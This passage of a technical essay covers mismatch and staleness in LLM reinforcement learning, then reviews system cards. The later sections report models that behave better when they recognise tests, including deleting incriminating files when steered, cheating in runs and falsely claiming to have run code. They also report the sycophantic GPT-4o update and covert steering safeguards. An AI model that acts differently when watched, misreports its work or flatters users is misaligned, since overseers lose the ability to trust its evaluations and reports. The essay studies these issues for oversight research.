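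Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, tested the two problems separately by training Qwen3-0.6B for 40 steps on a number puzzle. In one condition the sampler used 8-bit numbers, and in another it kept the model's initial weights throughout. Test accuracy was 8.2% before training and 46.5% after training with fresh, matching samples. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

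| Correction | 8-bit sampler | Stale sampler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4 | 0.2 |
| Importance ratios, capped at 2 | 43.2 | 20.9 |
| Score centering | 46.5 | 12.2 |
| Both | 46.0 | 32.0 |

At each position, score centering subtracts the sampler's average gradient from the gradient of the sampled token. It fully repaired the numerical problem, but no correction fully repaired staleness. Li, Zhou and Lan explain that the numerical gap stays roughly constant during training, while staleness grows because each biased update moves the policy farther from the sampler, which makes the next update more biased. The experiment doesn't show how much of the lost accuracy came from the first-order approximation, because capping the ratios also adds bias and uneven ratios make the gradient noisier.

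*The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* (2026) distinguishes the policy inside the training program from the one that developers deploy, which generates text for users through the inference software. A theorem showing that training improves the first policy does not automatically apply to the second, even when both use the same weights.

### Why expert routing makes both problems worse

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router in each layer scores the experts and sends each token to the few with the highest scores. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the router selects, and the token then passes through different weights. Staleness has the same effect, because an update can change both the router's choices and the experts.

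*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the log-odds that the two programs gave each sampled token. In a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, the differences were small and consistent with rounding. In a mixture-of-experts model, most differences were also small, but a few were very large. Large differences were more common when the programs had chosen different experts in more layers.

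These rare differences make exact correction impractical. If e^ε is the factor by which the odds differ and p is the token's probability in the training program, the importance ratio is

p + (1 − p)·e^ε.

In a trained mixture-of-experts model, e^ε averaged 7, but its square averaged 9.2 million. The factor 1 − p reduces the effect on tokens the model is confident about. Even so, Yu and colleagues calculate that their bound on the gradient's squared error is more than 20 times higher with the exact ratios than the corresponding figure without correction. They cap e^ε, which limits the ratio most tightly for tokens the model is confident about. Training with this cap gave the best average score on five mathematics benchmarks for all three models they tested.

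### Which Qwen runs collapsed

Zheng and colleagues tested their account on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, and each update took five to six GPU-hours. They trained the model on 4,096 mathematics problems, with responses of up to 32,768 tokens and a reward of 0 or 1. They sampled with 8-bit numbers and trained with 16-bit ones to make the numerical mismatch large. Their basic algorithm, MiniRL, uses the token-level surrogate, subtracts the average reward of responses to the same prompt, and applies PPO-style clipping.

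They also tested two versions of routing replay, which keeps the choice of experts fixed during updates. Vanilla routing replay (R2) reuses the experts that the training program selects with the old weights. Rollout routing replay (R3) reuses the experts that the sampling program selected, so it reduces the numerical mismatch as well as the effect of staleness.

The first runs made one update per batch, which leaves only the numerical mismatch.

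| Setting, one update per batch | Result |
|---|---|
| MiniRL | Stable, best score |
| MiniRL, dividing by response length | Stable, lower score |
| MiniRL without the numerical correction | Rapid collapse |
| MiniRL with R3 | Smaller mismatch, no gain in score |
| MiniRL with R3, without the numerical correction | Rapid collapse |

These results support the importance ratio as a necessary part of the objective. They give more mixed evidence that a valid first-order approximation keeps training stable. Dividing by response length breaks the approximation, since it gives a token in a 1,000-token response ten times the weight of one in a 10,000-token response, yet the run that did this stayed stable. R3 brought the two policies closer without improving the score. Zheng and colleagues suspect this is because replay changes the policy being trained. The updates improve a model that uses the recorded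 experts, while the deployed model selects its own experts.

The next runs made two, four or eight updates per batch. With two or four, training collapsed early if either clipping or routing replay was missing. Both limit how far the policy moves from the one that generated the samples, and replay does this by preventing changes in routing. With both, R2 did better than R3 at two updates per batch, while R3 did better at four and eight. R2 could not keep training stable when staleness was high.

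This pattern fits the explanation of replay as a tradeoff. R2 leaves the policy unchanged in the first update of each batch, while R3 alters it in every update. The harm from altering the policy outweighs the benefit of a better approximation when samples are nearly fresh, but not when they are stale. The stable runs eventually reached similar peak scores regardless of how many updates they made per batch, so moderate staleness did little lasting harm when training controlled it.

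Zheng and colleagues monitored reward, accuracy, entropy and the divergence between the two programs. None of these is the remainder itself.

### Error bounds that grow with length

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how far the surrogate's prediction can be from the true change in reward. For rewards between 0 and 1, the classical bound is

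T(T − 1)·δ,

where δ here means the largest KL divergence between the two policies at any single token. The bound grows with the square of the length because a change at any token can affect all the later ones. With 4,096 tokens and δ = 0.0001 nats, it is 1,677, although the reward can't change by more than 1.

Limiting more carefully how much the text before each token can shift gives a tighter bound. The classical argument adds up the total variation distance at every earlier token, so its limit on the shift grows in proportion to the number of earlier tokens. Adding up KL divergences and converting the total to a total variation distance gives a limit that grows only with the square root of that number, which reduces the bound to 35. If the KL divergence over a whole response is only 0.01 nats, the bound falls to 8.2, and using smaller, directly measured total variation distances lowers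 it to 4.1.

The guarantee is still vacuous in this example, although Li and colleagues describe it as the first non-vacuous guarantee of improvement for long responses. The theorem guarantees an improvement when the surrogate predicts a gain larger than the bound, which is 4.1 here, while the reward ranges only from 0 to 1. The predicted gain is at most the standard deviation of the reward, which can't exceed 0.5, times the standard deviation of the sum of the δ_t = ρ_t − 1. For small changes, the variance of that sum is about twice the total KL divergence, so its standard deviation is about 0.14 and the predicted gain is at most about 0.07.

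A simpler bound is more informative in this case. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected reward can't change by more than the total variation distance between the two distributions over whole responses. That distance is 0.05 in the example, so the update can't lower the expected reward by more than 0.05, whatever the surrogate predicts.

The guarantee can become meaningful for much smaller updates, because the bound shrinks in proportion to the divergence, while the largest possible gain shrinks only with its square root. If the divergence is spread evenly over 4,096 tokens, the two are equal at about 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ nats per token, where the largest possible gain is 0.6 percentage points. For a 100-token response, they are equal at 3 × 10⁻⁵ nats per token, where the largest possible gain is 3.8 points. The bound is also tighter if most of the change is near the end of the response, since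 fewer later tokens depend on it.

Qi and colleagues derived a bound that uses the average total variation distance at each token, summed over the response, instead of the distance at the worst token. Their bound doesn't grow with the square of the response length. But for rewards between 0 and 1, it subtracts four times that sum from the predicted gain, which can never exceed the sum itself, so the bound can limit a loss but can't prove an improvement.

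### Why a small average doesn't protect the worst token

All of Li and colleagues' bounds use the largest divergence at any token, which a limit on the average divergence doesn't bound. Suppose one piece of preceding text occurs with probability p, and the two policies' next-token distributions diverge by 1 nat after it and agree everywhere else. The expected divergence over a response is then p, which can be arbitrarily close to zero, while the largest divergence at any token is still 1 nat.

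Clipping individual tokens doesn't restore the guarantee either. It removes some terms from the gradient, but the theorem depends on how much the policies differ, and they still differ by just as much at those tokens. PPO's clipping can also fail to limit the worst errors. Suppose the sampling program gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the training program, having chosen different experts, gives it 0.9, so the ratio is 900. (Li and colleagues state these probabilities the other way round, which would give a ratio of about 0.001.) If the response earned less than average, PPO uses the unclipped ratio, and the token receives 900 times the normal weight because of a difference in routing.

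Their alternative, trust region masking, discards whole responses:

1. Store the sampling policy's probabilities for every possible token at each position.
2. Compute the exact KL divergence from the sampling policy to the current one at each position.
3. Leave the response out of the update if any of these divergences exceeds a threshold.
4. Divide the remaining gradient by the original number of responses, so that discarded ones count as zero.

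Masking doesn't provide the missing guarantee, because the theorem requires the divergence to stay below the threshold in every text the model could produce, including those outside the batch. Li and colleagues acknowledge that masking removes nothing when this condition holds, and that the bound doesn't apply when it fails. Masking can still show that the condition has failed and remove some very noisy gradients.

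A second theorem drops this condition but subtracts the share of discarded responses from the guaranteed improvement. At the suggested minimum acceptance rate of 70%, this alone allows the reward to fall by 0.3. The theorem also needs a separate limit on the error in the accepted responses. Even if every ratio is within about 0.1% of 1, the product of 4,095 later ratios can differ from 1 by as much as 59.

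The experiments used Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems. Training with PPO clipping was less stable than training with importance ratios alone, while masking kept training stable. A limit of 0.05 nats on the worst token worked, as did a limit of 0.001 on the average over a response. Looser limits of 0.1 and 0.002 each failed alone but worked when combined. The average limit worked despite having little theoretical support, and average limits also did well in the early TRPO experiments. These practical thresholds are far from the theoretical ones. If δ rose from 0.0001 to 0.05 and the total divergence stayed the same, the bound would rise from 8.2 to 183.

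Masking on the worst token also discards long responses more often than short ones. If each token independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking the limit, about 90% of 1,000-token responses are kept, but only about 37% of 10,000-token ones. Li and colleagues propose scores that average over the response to reduce this bias, which could discourage long reasoning.

### A few bad updates

Qi and colleagues looked for the updates that cause collapse. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already sometimes solve, so a stable algorithm should eventually solve them all. Plain importance sampling and MiniRL both collapsed. Their method, DPPO, limits the change in a token's probability instead of the probability ratio, and reached almost perfect accuracy.

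They then added the smallest restriction that would make plain importance sampling work, which was to block updates from below-average responses when the sampled token's probability had already fallen by at least 0.5 from its value in the sampling program. The blocked updates made up no more than 0.5% of all updates. A threshold of 0.8 was too loose, and the method also failed when they measured the fall from the training program's recomputed probability.

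This is strong evidence that a small number of tokens far from the sampling policy can ruin a run, because the researchers changed only how training handled those tokens. It doesn't prove that dropping the products of δs was the cause. Qi and colleagues suggest that penalizing a token to which the model assigns high probability may damage the model's existing knowledge, which could happen even with an exact gradient.

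In the Qwen runs, Zheng and colleagues used clipping and replay to keep MiniRL stable, even though it measures each change from the training program's version of the old policy. Qi and colleagues found instead that measuring from that version made even DPPO collapse. The two studies used different models, data and numerical precision, so it isn't clear which difference matters. In a larger test by Qi and colleagues on the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, DPPO without routing replay outperformed the older methods with it.

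### Measured gains with stale samples

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Stale but Stable*, trained the same 30-billion-parameter base model asynchronously, sending new weights to the sampler after either every update or every eighth update. Their method, SAT, applies tighter clipping to the 10% of tokens whose probabilities have changed most in relative terms. If the normal upper limit is 1.2, the limit falls to about 1.1 for a token just past the cutoff and to 1.04 for one twice as far out.

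The table shows the best score each method reached during training when tested on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that clips based on the geometric mean of a response's token ratios. In the earlier example, that mean is 1.001, while the product of the ratios is 60.

| Method | New weights every update | New weights every 8 updates |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 31.3 | 30.2, then collapsed |
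| GSPO | 32.3 | 31.5, then collapsed |
| GSPO with R3 | 34.0 | 33.1 |
| DPPO | 34.0 | 32.7 |
| SAT with GSPO | 34.2 | 32.7 |
| SAT with GSPO and R3 | 35.8 | 34.8 |

Staleness lowered the best scores of GRPO and GSPO by only about a point, but most of the damage came after the peak. One run with infrequent weight updates peaked near 34% and then fell to about 14%. A developer who saved the model before the collapse would have lost little. The differences between the stable methods are also uncertain. Adding SAT to GSPO with R3 gained less than 2 points, but each score comes from 240 answers, so sampling error alone could be up to about 3 points. Choosing the best checkpoint also favors lucky results. Yang and colleagues say that SAT, like PPO's clipping, doesn't impose a hard trust region.

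Lee, Lyou and colleagues (2026) found in *QUATRO* that GSPO became unstable when they raised the learning rate tenfold or made up to five updates with each sample. As training deteriorated, many more responses fell outside the clipping range. Their method, which instead penalizes the KL divergence separately for each prompt, remained stable under both changes. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) tested up to 16 updates per batch. Its correction helped at every level, but accuracy still declined as the number of updates rose.

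The speed gained by training on stale samples can outweigh the drawbacks. *AsyncOPD* (Kang, Galim et al., 2026) studied distillation, in which a student model generates text and a teacher model scores its tokens. Its asynchronous system trained 1.6 to 3.8 times as fast as a synchronous one and reached comparable accuracy. The best correction for staleness, which differed from those used in reinforcement learning, recomputed each token's score with the current student and didn't clip. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) also challenges the common practice of keeping samples as fresh as possible.

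### Lost reward and safety

These runs show unstable training and lost reward, mostly on mathematics problems. They don't show that approximation errors made a model more harmful or less honest. Such a collapse is also easy to notice, because the score falls and the text often degenerates, so developers are unlikely to release the resulting model.

Qi and colleagues' experiments with human preference data come closest to alignment training. They trained one model on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness, and another on a general preference dataset. On both datasets, DPPO raised the learned reward faster than GRPO and to a higher final level. The model trained on HH-RLHF also had a length-adjusted win rate of 80.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction following. Neither measure separately tests how the model responds to harmful requests. A higher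 learned reward also may not mean better behavior, since a more stable algorithm could exploit flaws in that reward more effectively.

Researchers could test for a safety effect by saving one model from a well-corrected run and one from a poorly corrected run at the same reward, before either run collapses. They could then give both models the same harmful requests and honesty tests.

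## What developers report about released models

Models from training runs that collapse seldom reach users, but an approximation could fail without causing a collapse and leave a released model less safe. Showing that this happened requires evidence that the developer relied on a local approximation, that the model or its inputs left the region where the approximation was accurate, and that this departure caused the failure. Most of the public evidence is in developers' own documents, especially system cards, the reports on testing that they publish with new models.

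### Suppressing a model's recognition of tests

Models often recognize that they are being tested, and may behave better when they do. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) used steering to estimate how much of the model's good behavior depended on this recognition.

They chose 14 vectors that they suspected might represent it. Ten came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many separate features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four were differences between the activations for paired prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They pushed the model away from each vector at every token, then counted how often it misbehaved in scenarios where it could, for example, delete evidence.

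| Test | Unsteered model mentions a test | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Highest rate when steered | Older Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | A few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not reported |

In the honeypot test, all the vectors made the model mention tests less often, but most raised the rate of misaligned actions to no more than 5%, and some didn't change it. As a control, the researchers steered with ten random features of the same length as the other features. These produced no misaligned actions, which is good evidence that strong steering alone doesn't cause them. The control is weaker for the four paired-prompt vectors because their lengths varied.

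Anthropic points out that the steered model never did worse than Claude Sonnet 4. The gap is wide for research sabotage. For the honeypots, 8 misaligned actions in 100 prompts are compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 15%, so the comparison with Sonnet 4's 11% is weak evidence that the steered model does no worse.

### What the steered model stands for

The researchers tuned the steering strength by trial and error, looking for the largest visible effect that didn't seriously degrade the text. A classifier removed garbled transcripts. Long conversations needed a lower strength than single prompts. This tuning is close to the direct search for a usable range that researchers studying steering strength recommend, and it doesn't require the effect to be proportional to the strength.

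Interpreting the results requires an approximation, however. To learn how Claude Sonnet 4.5 would behave if it didn't suspect a test, one has to treat the steered model as the original without its suspicion. That is reasonable only if steering changes little else.

In one honeypot transcript, the unsteered model refused to delete incriminating files, while the steered model deleted them without any of the reasoning that usually precedes such an action. Anthropic suggests that steering may have made the model take every available action without considering the ethics, or may have impaired its reasoning. Removing garbled transcripts wouldn't exclude those in which the model was impaired but still wrote fluently. A steering vector could also combine recognition of tests with ethical behavior, although Anthropic considers this less likely because the paired prompts didn't mention good or bad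 conduct.

Observations without steering give some independent support. In 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model, four of the features weakly predicted which responses were misaligned, even among those that didn't mention a test. The features therefore seem to matter when the model runs without steering, but they explain only a small part of the variation in its behavior.

### Strengths and controls in the 2026 cards

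In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic extended the steering tests to deception, sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and knowledge of biology. Steering modestly increased the model's cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from operators, according to a passage thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. This may mean that the model would cooperate with misuse more often in real use than in tests. Alternatively, suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognizes misuse, in which case the suspicion would also protect it in real use.

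thezvi adds that steering reduced how often the model mentioned being tested but had little effect on unspoken recognition. If the model still recognized the tests, a small change in its behavior could greatly understate how much that recognition matters.

The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview describes the strength more exactly. Anthropic scaled the vectors so that a strength of 1 equaled the average length of an activation in the middle layer, then used 0.1, roughly the highest strength that kept degenerate or otherwise unusual outputs negligible. A single push of that size, at right angles to an activation, turns it by about 6 degrees. But the vectors covered all layers, and pushes can accumulate as activations pass through the network. Ten such pushes in the same direction would turn the activation by 45 degrees if nothing counteracted them.

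The controls were also better matched, because the researchers built them with the same procedure as the test vectors. They used pairs of neutral sentences, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving. Suppressing recognition of tests moderately increased misaligned behavior, mostly cooperation with human misuse. Effects on deception were small, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. The steered model still misbehaved less than the unsteered Claude Opus 4.6.

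Anthropic ran these experiments on an early version of Mythos Preview, with slightly different scenarios from the main audit. The company also used a similar contrast between prompts to build a separate vector for detecting when the model recognized a test. That vector was noisy and agreed only weakly with another method of reading the activations. This is some reason to doubt that a difference of averages captures the whole concept. A vector that captures only part of the concept would leave the rest in place.

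### From steering to reading

Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 analyzes the model's internals by reading activations instead of changing them. It uses a method that Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). One language model turns an activation into a written description, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description.

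In one example, an early version of Mythos 5.1 reported that a game strategy had won decisively "in my runs", although it had no way to run code. The descriptions of its activations at that point included the phrase "never actually ran it". Reading activations can't push a model into unfamiliar ones, which is the main worry about steering. But reading can't show how the model would behave without the internal state being described, and the training method doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions.

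Models recognize tests more often than they used to, but the effect on their behavior remains uncertain. In the June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic called the behavioral effects so far "modest". *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's reading method later flagged 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. A flag means that a judge model found a link between recognition of a test and a concrete choice. cheema objects that the Mythos 5.2 card contains almost no estimate of the effect's size or direction.

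Changing the prompt can test the effect without altering the activations. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a test in which one added line told the model that its environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. These figures are tentative because the work took a couple of days and the comparison used a single artificial environment. The line also increases the model's suspicion that it is being tested, whereas steering tries to remove that suspicion, and the two effects may differ in size.

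For all the models in these cards, Anthropic used steering only in testing. An inaccurate approximation could have given Anthropic a misleading estimate of safety, but it couldn't have caused the released model to misbehave.

### Amplifying the change between two models

The Claude Sonnet 4.5 card also contains a linear extrapolation that involves no steering vector. Before choosing each token, a language model gives every candidate a score called a logit. Anthropic combined the logits of a new model and an older one:

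amplified = new + α·(new − old).

Setting α = 0 gives the new model, and α = −1 gives the old one. Setting α = 1 goes as far past the new model as the new model is from the old one. Suppose a model faces a yes-or-no choice, and the probability of a rare action rose from 1% in the old model to 2% in the new one. Amplification raises it to 4.0% at α = 1 and 7.7% at α = 2, so testers need fewer samples to find the action.

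The researchers amplified the change from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5. Mentions of being in a test appeared more often and earlier in the amplified version's responses. The responses were also blunter, and replies to mistaken users sometimes opened with an offer of a "reality check". Anthropic suggests that reductions in sycophancy could lead to rudeness if extrapolated too far.

This method doesn't need to be accurate to work as a search tool, because testers can check afterward whether the new model itself ever takes the action. Using it to predict the result of further training would be a first-order approximation, and the card reports no test of that prediction.

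### Hidden steering in a commercial model

In June 2026, Anthropic came closer to using steering in a product. The original card for Claude Fable 5, quoted by Willison (2026), described safeguards against requests for help developing frontier language models. These safeguards would make the model less effective, without notice to the user, through methods such as rewritten prompts, steering vectors or small sets of additional trained weights. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

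Anthropic reversed this decision within 48 hours after strong protest, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card*. Requests that trigger the safeguard now go visibly to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the June 11 changelog of its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, Anthropic confirms that it changed how the safeguards behave.

The protest was about secrecy, and no one showed that a steering vector had been too strong or had affected the wrong requests. Under the plan, such an error would have been hard to notice. If a classifier had mistaken an ordinary programming request for a forbidden one, the user would have received a worse answer with no sign that steering was the cause.

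### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

A well-documented failure of alignment training in a released model is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI finished rolling out on April 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of April 27 and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day.

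OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains updates to GPT-4o first on examples of ideal responses, then with reinforcement learning on a weighted combination of reward signals. The sycophantic update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company had first attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, in a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025).

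Before release, offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mainly with harm by malicious users, and none of the release tests tracked sycophancy. OpenAI has since promised to add a test for sycophancy and to let behavioral problems block a launch.

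According to this explanation, the objective was at fault. If users reward agreement, an exact optimizer would also learn to agree too much, as in the experiments on reward overoptimization. OpenAI doesn't name its reinforcement learning algorithm or report a KL penalty, a step size or a divergence from the previous model. A poor local approximation could have made the problem worse, but OpenAI's account gives no evidence that it did.

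### Changes tested one at a time

The account points to an informal approximation in how OpenAI develops updates. The company often tests many small training changes separately, then combines them into one model. Each change in the April update had looked beneficial by itself. Expecting the combination to be equally good assumes that the separate effects roughly add up, which is a first-order approximation around the existing training process. This approximation ignores interactions between the changes.

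Suppose a model gives sycophantic answers 1% of the time, and each of three changes adds 1 to the log-odds of a sycophantic answer. Each change alone raises the rate to 2.7%, an increase that a small test could miss. Summing the separate increases predicts a rate of 6.0%, but the three changes together raise it to 16.9%.

OpenAI also evaluated the combined model, so it didn't rely entirely on adding the effects of the individual changes. But that evaluation didn't measure sycophancy, so it couldn't reveal the error. The effects may instead have added up, with each too small to notice alone. Training versions of the model with one change removed at a time would distinguish these explanations, but OpenAI reports no such results.

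### Why a traced case would be hard to see

None of these cases meets all three conditions. Steering tests involve a local intervention, but the cards don't show where its effect stops being linear. The misbehavior in those tests also occurred in modified models during testing. The GPT-4o update caused a real failure, but the explanation concerns rewards and missing tests.

That doesn't show that such failures are rare. An outsider who can query a model before and after an update can measure how its behavior changed. If the developer provides token probabilities, the outsider can also estimate the KL divergence between the two versions. But the same divergence could result from a few long steps or thousands of short ones, so an outsider can't use it to tell how accurate the approximation was at each step. Checking the accuracy, or repeating the training with a better approximation, requires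 samples, intermediate weights and settings that normally only the developer has.

Developers also have little practical reason to check whether the approximation's remainder caused an incident. OpenAI could protect users by restoring the old model and prevent a repeat by testing for sycophancy, without knowing the mathematical cause.

When a service fine-tunes a model on a customer's data, the tuned model needs its own safety tests, because even harmless data can weaken refusals. Failing those tests counts as a failure of a local approximation of safety only if the provider relied on one and measurements show that the tuned weights left the region where it is valid. A provider that used ordinary fine-tuning, with no projection or similar safeguard, made no such approximation.
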